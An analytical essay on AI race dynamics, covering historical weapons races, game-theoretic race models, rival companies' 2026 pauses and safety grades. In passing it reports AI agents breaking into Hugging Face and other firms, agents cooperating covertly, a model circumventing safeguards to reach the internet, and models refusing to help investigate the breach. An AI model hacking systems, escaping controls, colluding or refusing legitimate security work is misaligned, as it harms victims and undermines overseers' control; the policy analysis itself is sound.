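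These companies would probably be slower without American leaders to learn from. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do in one year the research that would take an equally able Chinese company 1.9 years.

Chinese developers have also had a lot of help from American technology. Parekh describes how they used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented Nvidia chips in other countries, and trained their own models on the answers of American ones. In November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved to block all three. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that such pressure could increase the lag to nine months. If the lag grows much beyond that, Chinese companies probably depended heavily on these sources to keep up; otherwise, they can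 do more by themselves than many Americans think.

### How the number grows

The number of actors that can build a given system rises quickly. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Suppose training a certain model takes a tenth of today's capacity for three months. At that growth rate, the same training would take 3% of the world's capacity after one year, less than 1% after two and about 0.3% after three. At most ten actors can each have a tenth of the world's capacity, but more than 300 could each have 0.3%. Better training methods would make the number of actors grow faster.

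But the leaders benefit from the same growth and use it to train larger models. A company that can afford to train today's best model three years from now may be just as far behind the frontier then as it is now. So the number of possible leaders could stay small while the number of companies able to build something dangerous keeps rising.

Leaders also speed up the process by publishing their methods and releasing their models. Once a developer has put a model's weights online, it can't take them back. Cain recounts that when rogue AI agents broke into the American company Hugging Face in 2026, its security team found that the best American models refused to help investigate. The team downloaded GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, and used that instead. A downloaded model gives people a starting point for further training and an assistant for their research, though it doesn't enable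 them to build a better one from scratch.

Theft could have a larger effect. Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing a model or its training secrets, and that the leading companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. A thief would still need chips to run the model and improve it. But as AI does more of the work of AI research, a stolen model might help a follower take the lead.

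Most of these routes require somebody to have built a model already, because a model has to exist before anyone can copy its answers or steal it. A leader that says others would soon have the technology anyway may be describing a consequence of its own decision to build it. Cheaper chips are the main exception, because they would make the technology easier to build even if every leader stopped.

The claim that many actors could build a system therefore has to include a date. If only three companies could train a particular model in 2027 but fifty could in 2032, the later number does not justify training it in 2027.

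## Whether rivals slow down when one side does

The no-agreement claim is that rivals will keep building even if one side holds back. This is hard to check during a race, because each side keeps its plans secret. But historians have since read the rivals' papers from several twentieth-century races, and can compare what governments feared with what their rivals were doing.

### Rivals who were far behind

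In 1939, physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would be first to build an atomic bomb. They had good reason, since chemists in Berlin had just discovered how to split uranium atoms, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, had stayed in Germany. The American project that grew out of this fear employed about 130,000 people at its peak.

The German project was tiny in comparison. According to Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), the German army concluded by early 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. When Germany collapsed in 1945, its physicists still had no reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had built one in December 1942.

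The Allies learned most of this in November 1944, when an American intelligence mission found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat had helped to start the British project because he feared a German bomb. By then he was working at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. He left on Christmas Eve, after hearing that the Germans had given up.

Joseph Rotblat was apparently the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that many of the others stayed to find out whether their calculations were right. Some hoped to shorten the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that its staff never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered. Fear of a rival had started the project,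 but by 1944 other motives were enough to keep it going.

The "missile gap" was a similar mistake. In 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 missiles capable of reaching the United States by 1961, or 1962 at the latest. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence secretly estimated that it had 10 to 25. Even that was too high, and the United States already had more of these missiles than the Soviet Union did.

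Kennedy's government still deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), Desmond Ball attributes this largely to campaign promises and pressure from the air force and Congress. Robert McNamara, defence secretary throughout, admitted in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so many weapons if it had known more about Soviet plans. By about 1970 the Soviet Union really did have more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

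This is a fairly good example of a mistaken belief helping to create a race. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to build missiles, including their humiliation over Cuba in 1962, and they would probably have built many anyway.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. That October, a committee of scientists advised the American government on whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb. All eight members present opposed a crash programme, and six of them thought the United States should never build the weapon.

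The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting every country to pledge not to develop it. Their plan didn't depend on trusting Moscow, because they thought other countries could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, and America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with.

On January 31, 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes, President Truman asked three advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he decided to go ahead with an American one. Nobody ever asked the Soviet government to pledge not to build the bomb.

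Truman was right that the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) shows that Soviet physicists had been studying the idea for several years, and that Andrei Sakharov had a promising design by late 1948. But the Soviet government gave the formal order to develop the bomb less than four weeks after Truman announced his decision. The Americans tested their first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviets tested a bomb that made limited use of fusion in August 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

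Historians still disagree about whether the pledge could have worked. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness, and carried on. Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on American nuclear weapons, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited even if they had. It would have detected the first Soviet test and could then have built its own hydrogen bomb while its large stock of atomic bombs protected it. Both men could be right. Sakharov's view supports the no-agreement claim, while York's suggests that the claim did not justify hurrying.

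Hyams (2026), a former technology executive, contrasts the AI race with the international cooperation on nuclear technology that followed the Soviet bomb in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*. But that cooperation came late. When the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, the United States and the Soviet Union already had hydrogen bombs.

### When the other side cheats

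In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. This was a small sacrifice, because his advisers saw little use for the weapons in a country that had nuclear ones. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons worldwide but included no inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its own programme, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas (2012). In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, which the government blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain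 in 1989.

Many people in the Soviet programme believed that the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by using double agents to pass false reports of a secret biological programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, says in his memoir *Biohazard* that he believed in the American programme until he toured the American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of it. Like Rotblat, he then resigned.

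For twenty years, the United States received nothing in return for its restraint. When it learned this, it pressed for inspections but did not resume making biological weapons, because it still had no need for them. The no-agreement claim was true in this case, but it was not a good reason to build the weapons.

Rivals sometimes match one side's restraint. In June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Eight weeks later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that he was withdrawing most of America's short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar measures eight days later.

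These cases are too few to support a general rule, particularly as people choose them knowing how they ended. Secret programmes make the record even less reliable. In 1944 a careful observer could still have mistaken the German bomb programme for a close rival, and in 1985 many would have wrongly called the biological weapons treaty a success. Some of our beliefs about current rivals are probably wrong in the same way, but we can't tell whether we are too frightened or too hopeful.

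### What happened after ChatGPT and the chip controls

There is good evidence that AI companies speed up when a rival does. Before ChatGPT, Google had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but did not release it widely, partly for fear of damaging its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within weeks, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT. Satya Nadella, the head of OpenAI's partner Microsoft, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". The Chinese company Baidu presented its own chatbot in March 2023.

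This shows more about releases than about research, since Google had already built the technology. But releases bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more research.

How companies respond when a rival holds back is much less clear, because few have held back publicly. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of its Claude model by spring 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic had not made this public when OpenAI released ChatGPT that autumn, so the release isn't really an example of a company refusing to match a rival's restraint.

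Amodei offers some evidence that competitors copy safety practices. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries some candidates may name a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic. He also thinks Anthropic's racing leads others to race. In any case, a company gives up much less by adopting a practice that attracts staff than by delaying a model.

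The American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022, were an attempt to slow a rival, not an act of restraint. In 2023, China restricted its exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. The next year it set up a state fund for the chip industry worth 344 billion yuan, about as much as the two previous funds combined. The controls also hurt DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

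China had been subsidizing its chip industry since at least 2014, so the export controls probably strengthened an existing policy. Their effect may also be difficult to undo. When the United States let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. They may have been bargaining, or worried about the chips' security, but a government that has been cut off once also has a reason not to depend on the same supplier again.

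### What rivals said in autumn 2026

Amodei's call on September 12, 2026 for a slower pace was a better test because everyone could see it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. and that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. At 12:30 p.m., Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

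Amodei may not have persuaded them. The day before, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with competitors. All the companies had seen the same alarming incidents that summer and were under the same pressure from employees and politicians.

Musk's record is also a reason to be cautious about trusting public statements. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training the most powerful models for at least six months, and that same month he incorporated xAI to build such models.

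Trump rejected a slowdown, and his adviser David Sacks dared the companies to slow down voluntarily. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety that Trump called "morally binding". They agreed to outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and policing themselves. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The accord supports the kind of monitoring Amodei wanted but contains no commitment to slow down.

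The Chinese government made no comparable move. Xi Jinping had been in Washington for a three-day summit just before the companies signed. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned talks on AI for November. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had produced no specific new developments on AI.

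The summit is weak evidence that China would refuse to slow down. Trump opposed a slowdown himself, so he was unlikely to find out whether Xi would accept one, and nobody seems to have made the offer, as with the hydrogen bomb.

### What rivals did

Two leading companies had already paused some training before Amodei's essay. OpenAI paused for two weeks after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also moved resources towards safety. Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own.

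OpenAI and Anthropic each had a frightening incident of their own, which would explain each pause even if the other company had done nothing. Anthropic may look like the follower because it announced its pause second, but that doesn't show that it started second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some people in the industry credited the employees' open letter on pacing, which both companies had endorsed within hours.

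OpenAI delayed training again in September when, according to Lotz, one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Altman also postponed OpenAI's public share sale so that the company could make safety decisions with confidence. Both delays were costly, and OpenAI deserves some credit for them. Meanwhile, it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and on the day of the White House accord it launched products meant to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant.

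Anthropic's six-week training delay, announced on November 30, came closer to restraint that a rival could reciprocate, because no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei was willing to extend the delay if necessary.

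Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The proposal might eventually restrict OpenAI a good deal, but it did not commit the company to delaying anything that week.

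By December 5, no competitor had publicly matched Anthropic's delay. Five days is too short to conclude that none will, since a company might need weeks to rearrange its training schedule. But competitors have little reason to join a delay that will end regardless of what they do.

So far, rivals have quickly copied Anthropic's words and, to some extent, its monitoring, but they have not copied its training delay. They have also slowed down when their own models frightened them. This record is more encouraging than we would expect if the no-agreement claim were true, but no AI company is yet known to have slowed down mainly because another did.

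An American slowdown would probably slow Chinese developers too, as Hyams expects, because they learn so much from American models. But their slowing down would not show that China had agreed to anything, and they could still use the time to catch up.

### Why inspection matters more than goodwill

Suppose you think there is a 70% chance that a rival would keep a promise to pause, and the rival then makes that promise. If it would have promised this whether or not it planned to cheat, the chance is still 70%.

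Now suppose you can send inspectors who would catch a cheating rival 80% of the time and never accuse an honest one. Given the 30% chance that the rival would cheat, there is a 6% chance that it cheats and passes inspection, and a 70% chance that it is honest and passes. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance that the rival is honest rises to 70/76, or about 92%. In a stag hunt, that increase could easily be enough to change your best choice from racing to stopping.

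Goodwill can start a bargain, as it did in 1991, but inspection also helps honest governments whose rivals don't believe them. The United States had given up biological weapons, but for over twenty years Soviet officials who suspected otherwise had no good way to check.

Some activities are much easier to inspect than others. Satellites can photograph missile sites, and a nuclear test in the atmosphere leaves radioactive traces that other countries can collect. A biological weapons laboratory is harder to recognize, because it can use much the same equipment as a vaccine factory.

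Some limits on AI would be easier to verify than others. A large data centre is as hard to hide as a missile site, and its cooling equipment gives a rough idea of its computing power, so satellites may be enough to enforce a limit on the number of chips in a country. A promise to pause training would be harder to check, as compliance with the biological weapons treaty is. The same chips can train a new model one week and run an existing one for customers the next, and the building looks the same from above. Checking a pause would probably require people or monitoring equipment inside the data centre.

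For companies, Amodei thinks embedded evaluators are the key to making such promises checkable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) doubts that these evaluators would be effective without the force of law. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them, whereas a company that invited its evaluators can also send them away. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers around them may also soon want a job at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between Enron and its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's fraud.

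These are strong reasons for a legal requirement, which Amodei also wants. Evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily are still better than none, because competitors would notice if the company removed them. But before giving up months of its lead, a competitor will want to know that the evaluators can report bad news without losing their access.

Inspectors also have to detect a violation early enough for the other side to respond. Fermi and Rabi could accept learning of a broken pledge from the first hydrogen bomb test, because the United States already had enough atomic bombs to deter an attack. If a hidden AI project could turn a few months' lead into lasting dominance, discovering it a year later would be too late to matter. People who expect a lead to be more decisive should therefore want faster and more intrusive inspections.

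Very little of this exists yet. The employees' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow AI deliberately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, wanted predictable, verifiable pacing instead of separate decisions to slow down after something goes wrong. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on could help their governments handle an accident, but it would not reveal a training run that one of them wanted to hide.

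## Whether it matters who gets there first

A company may accept that its work brings advanced AI closer and still think the world is safer with it in the race. It usually argues that it is careful and its rivals are not. Even if that is true, entering the race gives the rivals another competitor to beat, and they may take greater risks to stay ahead. Entry makes the world safer only if the company's extra care outweighs the extra danger its rivals create in response.

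### How much extra danger an entrant can afford to cause

Suppose the chance of disaster is 30% whichever existing developer finishes first. A careful company then enters the race. It has a one in four chance of winning, and if it wins, the chance of disaster is 15%. If the other developers carry on as before, the overall chance of disaster falls to 26.25%.

If the others respond by cutting corners, so that their own risk rises from 30% to 35%, the overall chance is back at 30%:

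0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 35% = 30%.

So if the other developers' risk rises by more than 5 points, the careful company has made the world more dangerous by joining. In general, if an entrant wins with probability *w* and reduces the risk by a fraction *r* when it does, the others' risk can rise by a fraction *wr*/(1 − *w*) before entry does net harm:

| | Wins 1 time in 10 | Wins 1 time in 4 | Wins 1 time in 2 |
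|---|---|---|---|
| **Reduces the risk by a tenth** | 1.1% | 3.3% | 10% |
| **Halves the risk** | 5.6% | 16.7% | 50% |

The extra danger includes any that comes from reaching advanced AI sooner, as usually happens when another competitor joins. If competition makes the entrant less careful too, so that it is always half as dangerous as its rivals, the limit in the example falls from a sixth to a seventh. Entry achieves almost nothing if the entrant wins mostly in cases where another careful company would otherwise have won. But if Amodei's "race to the top" worked, its rivals would become less dangerous, and entry could help even if the entrant never won.

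### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of how competition affects care is from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds AI first.
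4. If the winner's safety is *s*, the AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. If *e* is 0, teams don't care which of them succeeds, and if *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, the best team is 0.3 ahead of the next, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below 0.3 to overtake it. Winning that way is worth about 0.3 to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth the same, because an enmity of 0.5 halves the value of the leader's 0.6, so the second team has no reason to try. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so the danger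 comes from close races between teams that dislike each other.

If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose the same safety level, *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

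If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so weak teams take the largest risks.

These formulas give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 2, meaning that the possible range in skill is twice as large as the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions:

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
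|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| **Only their own** | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| **Everyone's** | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

A disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more hostility between them. Surprisingly, it is also more likely when teams know where they stand in the race. A team that knows it is weak or has a close rival has a reason to risk cutting corners on safety, while a team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

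Exceptions can occur when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams can then make the race safer, because only weak teams gamble and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. If *µ* is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. If the teams all know one another's capability, the same change raises the risk from about 10% to 22%.

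All the teams in this model have the same attitude to risk, so none is inherently more careful than the others. But the model suggests how strongly the others might react to a newcomer. With *µ* at 2 and enmity at 1, a fourth team raises the risk from 33% to 50% if teams don't know any capabilities, including their own, from 50% to 60% if they know only their own, and from 53% to 61% if they know everyone's. If an entrant wins one time in four and carries half the original risk when it does, it reduces the overall risk only if the risk when another team wins rises by less than a sixth. It would therefore do harm in the first two cases and barely help in the third. A one-in-four chance of winning is also generous, because in the model a team that takes more precautions lowers its score and wins less often.

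Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and reducing the enmity between them. In 2018, OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that was about to reach AGI, which would have had a similar effect.

### When a lead makes things worse

In this model, if all the competitors know each other's capabilities, a longer lead is always at least as safe as a shorter one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that whether a longer lead is safer depends on the country that is behind. If the rivalry is moderate, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a capable follower in a bitter rivalry will use it even while behind, and the danger then falls if it catches up.

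Some invented numbers show why. The follower loses 100 points if there is a disaster. If it waits until it understands the technology, it has a 20% chance of winning and causes no disasters. If it rushes, it has a 50% chance of winning and a 15% chance of causing a disaster.

| | Waits | Rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Losing costs 30 points** | −24 | −25.5 |
| **Losing costs 60 points** | −48 | −36 |
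| **Losing costs 60, but rushing wins only 25% of the time** | −48 | −51 |

The follower rushes only in the middle row, where it is desperate and has a real chance. If it drew level, it might have an even chance of winning without rushing, and so much less to gain by rushing. A plan to keep a careful company or country in front therefore works only if the lead is long enough to make rivals give up, or if rivals don't think losing would be terrible. American officials who describe second place as a catastrophe may be encouraging Chinese officials to see it the same way.

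Stafford and colleagues also found that making the riskiest technologies safer can backfire when competitors are avoiding them. In the first row of the table, the follower narrowly prefers to wait. If safety research reduced the chance of disaster from 15% to 12%, the follower's expected payoff from rushing would be −23.4, and it would rush. The chance of it causing a disaster would then rise from zero to 12%. A careful company that shares its safety methods could therefore increase the danger, though if its rivals are already rushing, better methods make them less dangerous.

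### When knowledge makes things worse

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a model of a race between two states. A race is *decisive* in this model if a small advantage in performance makes winning much more likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety does more to improve a state's chance of winning.

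Whether states should know each other's capabilities also depends on how decisive the race is. States compete less if they learn they are far apart, but drop their precautions if they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is safer than each state knowing only its own strength when luck matters a lot, but can be more dangerous when the race is very decisive. In their illustration, public knowledge becomes more dangerous at about the point where a lead equal to a tenth of what a state could gain by dropping all precautions gives it a 65% chance of winning.

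The paper compares the launch of Sputnik in 1957 with South Africa's secret nuclear weapons. Sputnik publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead and led the United States to hurry its own satellite, while South Africa's weapons set off no such race. The cases fit the model, but there are only a few of them, and they differed in many other ways.

The leading AI companies' public models are visibly close in capability. If more chips reliably produce a better model, the AI race combines public knowledge of rivals' capabilities with high decisiveness, which is the dangerous case. But the companies' unreleased models are much harder to compare. This also doesn't show that inspections are harmful, because the race models leave out agreements to slow down, and inspectors can check a rival's promise without publishing how good its AI models are.

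Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because its own care does less to prevent a disaster. This version probably fits AI better than one in which only the winner's care matters, since a company in third place can also lose control of a model.

### The assumptions behind a national race

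Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions behind the case for an American race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that if both are true, the race is extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

- *War.* A rival that understands what is coming has reason to attack American data centres before the project succeeds. The United States could avoid this risk if its rivals had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then it would have no need to race. It could try to hide the project, but data centres are hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Spies make this worse: if they can steal the technology, the American lead disappears, and if they can't,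 rivals have more reason to attack.
- *Loss of control.* To defeat every other army, AI would have to improve very suddenly, or rivals would keep up. Sudden improvement leaves the least time to work out how to control it, and an AI that can defeat every army is the worst kind to lose control of.
- *Tyranny at home.* The few people who control such an AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A hurried, secret project would leave little time to set up checks on them.

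Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is greater than one in nine. This threshold is much lower than the 60% in the earlier stag hunt, but only because they chose numbers that make racing almost worthless.

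Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who expect AI to let one state dominate the world. Someone who wants better AI for ordinary military and economic reasons doesn't have to accept either assumption. The two writers agree that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

*Against racing to AGI* makes a similar argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it would bring dominance, that a country's security depends on who gets it, and that a rival is racing. But they list five ways the race could end in catastrophe: AI takes over, people misuse AI that obeys them, a rival starts a preventive war, repeated disruptions make society collapse, or people gradually hand over power to AI. Getting AI to do what its makers intend directly solves only the first. If each had an independent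 5% chance, the total risk would be 23%, and removing AI takeover would reduce it only to 19%. A careful builder that is good at alignment may therefore improve the odds less than it expects.

Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that shows a model is dangerous helps only if the developer can stop. And if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

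Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff tables are less convincing. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, then reduce the value of racing because of these risks and because winning might not bring dominance. They end up with this table and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 3 |
| **A races** | A 3, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

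But A still never does worse by racing. If B holds back, A gets 3 either way, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A country with any doubt about its rival would therefore race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case depends on two claims that the table leaves out, that cooperation has further benefits and that a country's racing makes its rival more likely to race. If B would race 80% of the time against a racer but only 20% of the time otherwise, A can expect 2.4 by holding back and 1.4 by racing. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, a situation they consider unrealistic.

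### Authoritarian control as a separate harm

Someone can accept all these dangers and still reply that it matters who wins, because an authoritarian state that dominated the world would be a catastrophe even if its AI worked perfectly. Katzke and Futerman describe a case where this reply succeeds. In their case, the United States is about to build superintelligence, and its leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it and then either lose control or dominate the United States. If American leaders consider losing control and being dominated equally bad, they will build it.

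That result depends heavily on how bad Chinese dominance would be compared with human extinction. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. The 20% then consists of a 2% chance that China loses control and an 18% chance that it becomes dominant. If dominance is half as bad as extinction, holding back is as bad as an 11% chance of extinction, which is still slightly worse than building.

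But the United States might also keep control of its AI and lose its democracy. If there is a 10% chance that whoever controls a working American superintelligence would seize power, and that outcome is also half as bad as extinction, then building becomes as bad as a 14.5% chance of extinction, and holding back is better. A fairly small doubt about America's institutions is therefore enough to change the answer. So is a small change in the likelihood that China goes ahead, and an agreement might reduce that likelihood.

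People disagree about how to compare these harms. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. One reason to agree with him is that tyrannies have usually ended, but a tyranny armed with superintelligence might not. Even people who most fear such a tyranny should compare racing with other ways of preventing it, such as restricting chip exports or negotiating limits that inspectors can check.

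### How the careful developers have behaved

Among companies, the worse-builder claim is partly a claim about their records. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the broadest comparison. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. A score of 4.0 is an A:

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for existential safety |
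|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The same three companies led the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025). This is some evidence that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would replace it, particularly if the replacement were xAI or DeepSeek. The difference would be much smaller if it were OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

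Founders' opinions of their own carefulness are a poor guide to how careful their companies will be. Altman and Musk wanted OpenAI to beat Google, but OpenAI now scores only slightly higher than Google DeepMind, and Musk's newer company, xAI, scores far lower than both.

The index partly measures openness. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely particular models perform. The scores also don't measure whether a company would halve the chance of disaster, as in the break-even example, or reduce it by a tenth.

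The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some have made pausing depend on what competitors do. This suggests that competition makes careful companies less careful, though Anthropic's decision in November to delay a training run is evidence against that.

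Direct tests of models show clearer differences. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tried to get four companies' models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, while Google's and xAI's did not. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. If open-weight developers would take a careful company's place, these results support the worse-builder claim.

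But good safeguards against misuse do not show that a company can control its own models. In 2026, models from four large developers broke into outside systems. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents cooperated covertly before they attacked Hugging Face in July. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

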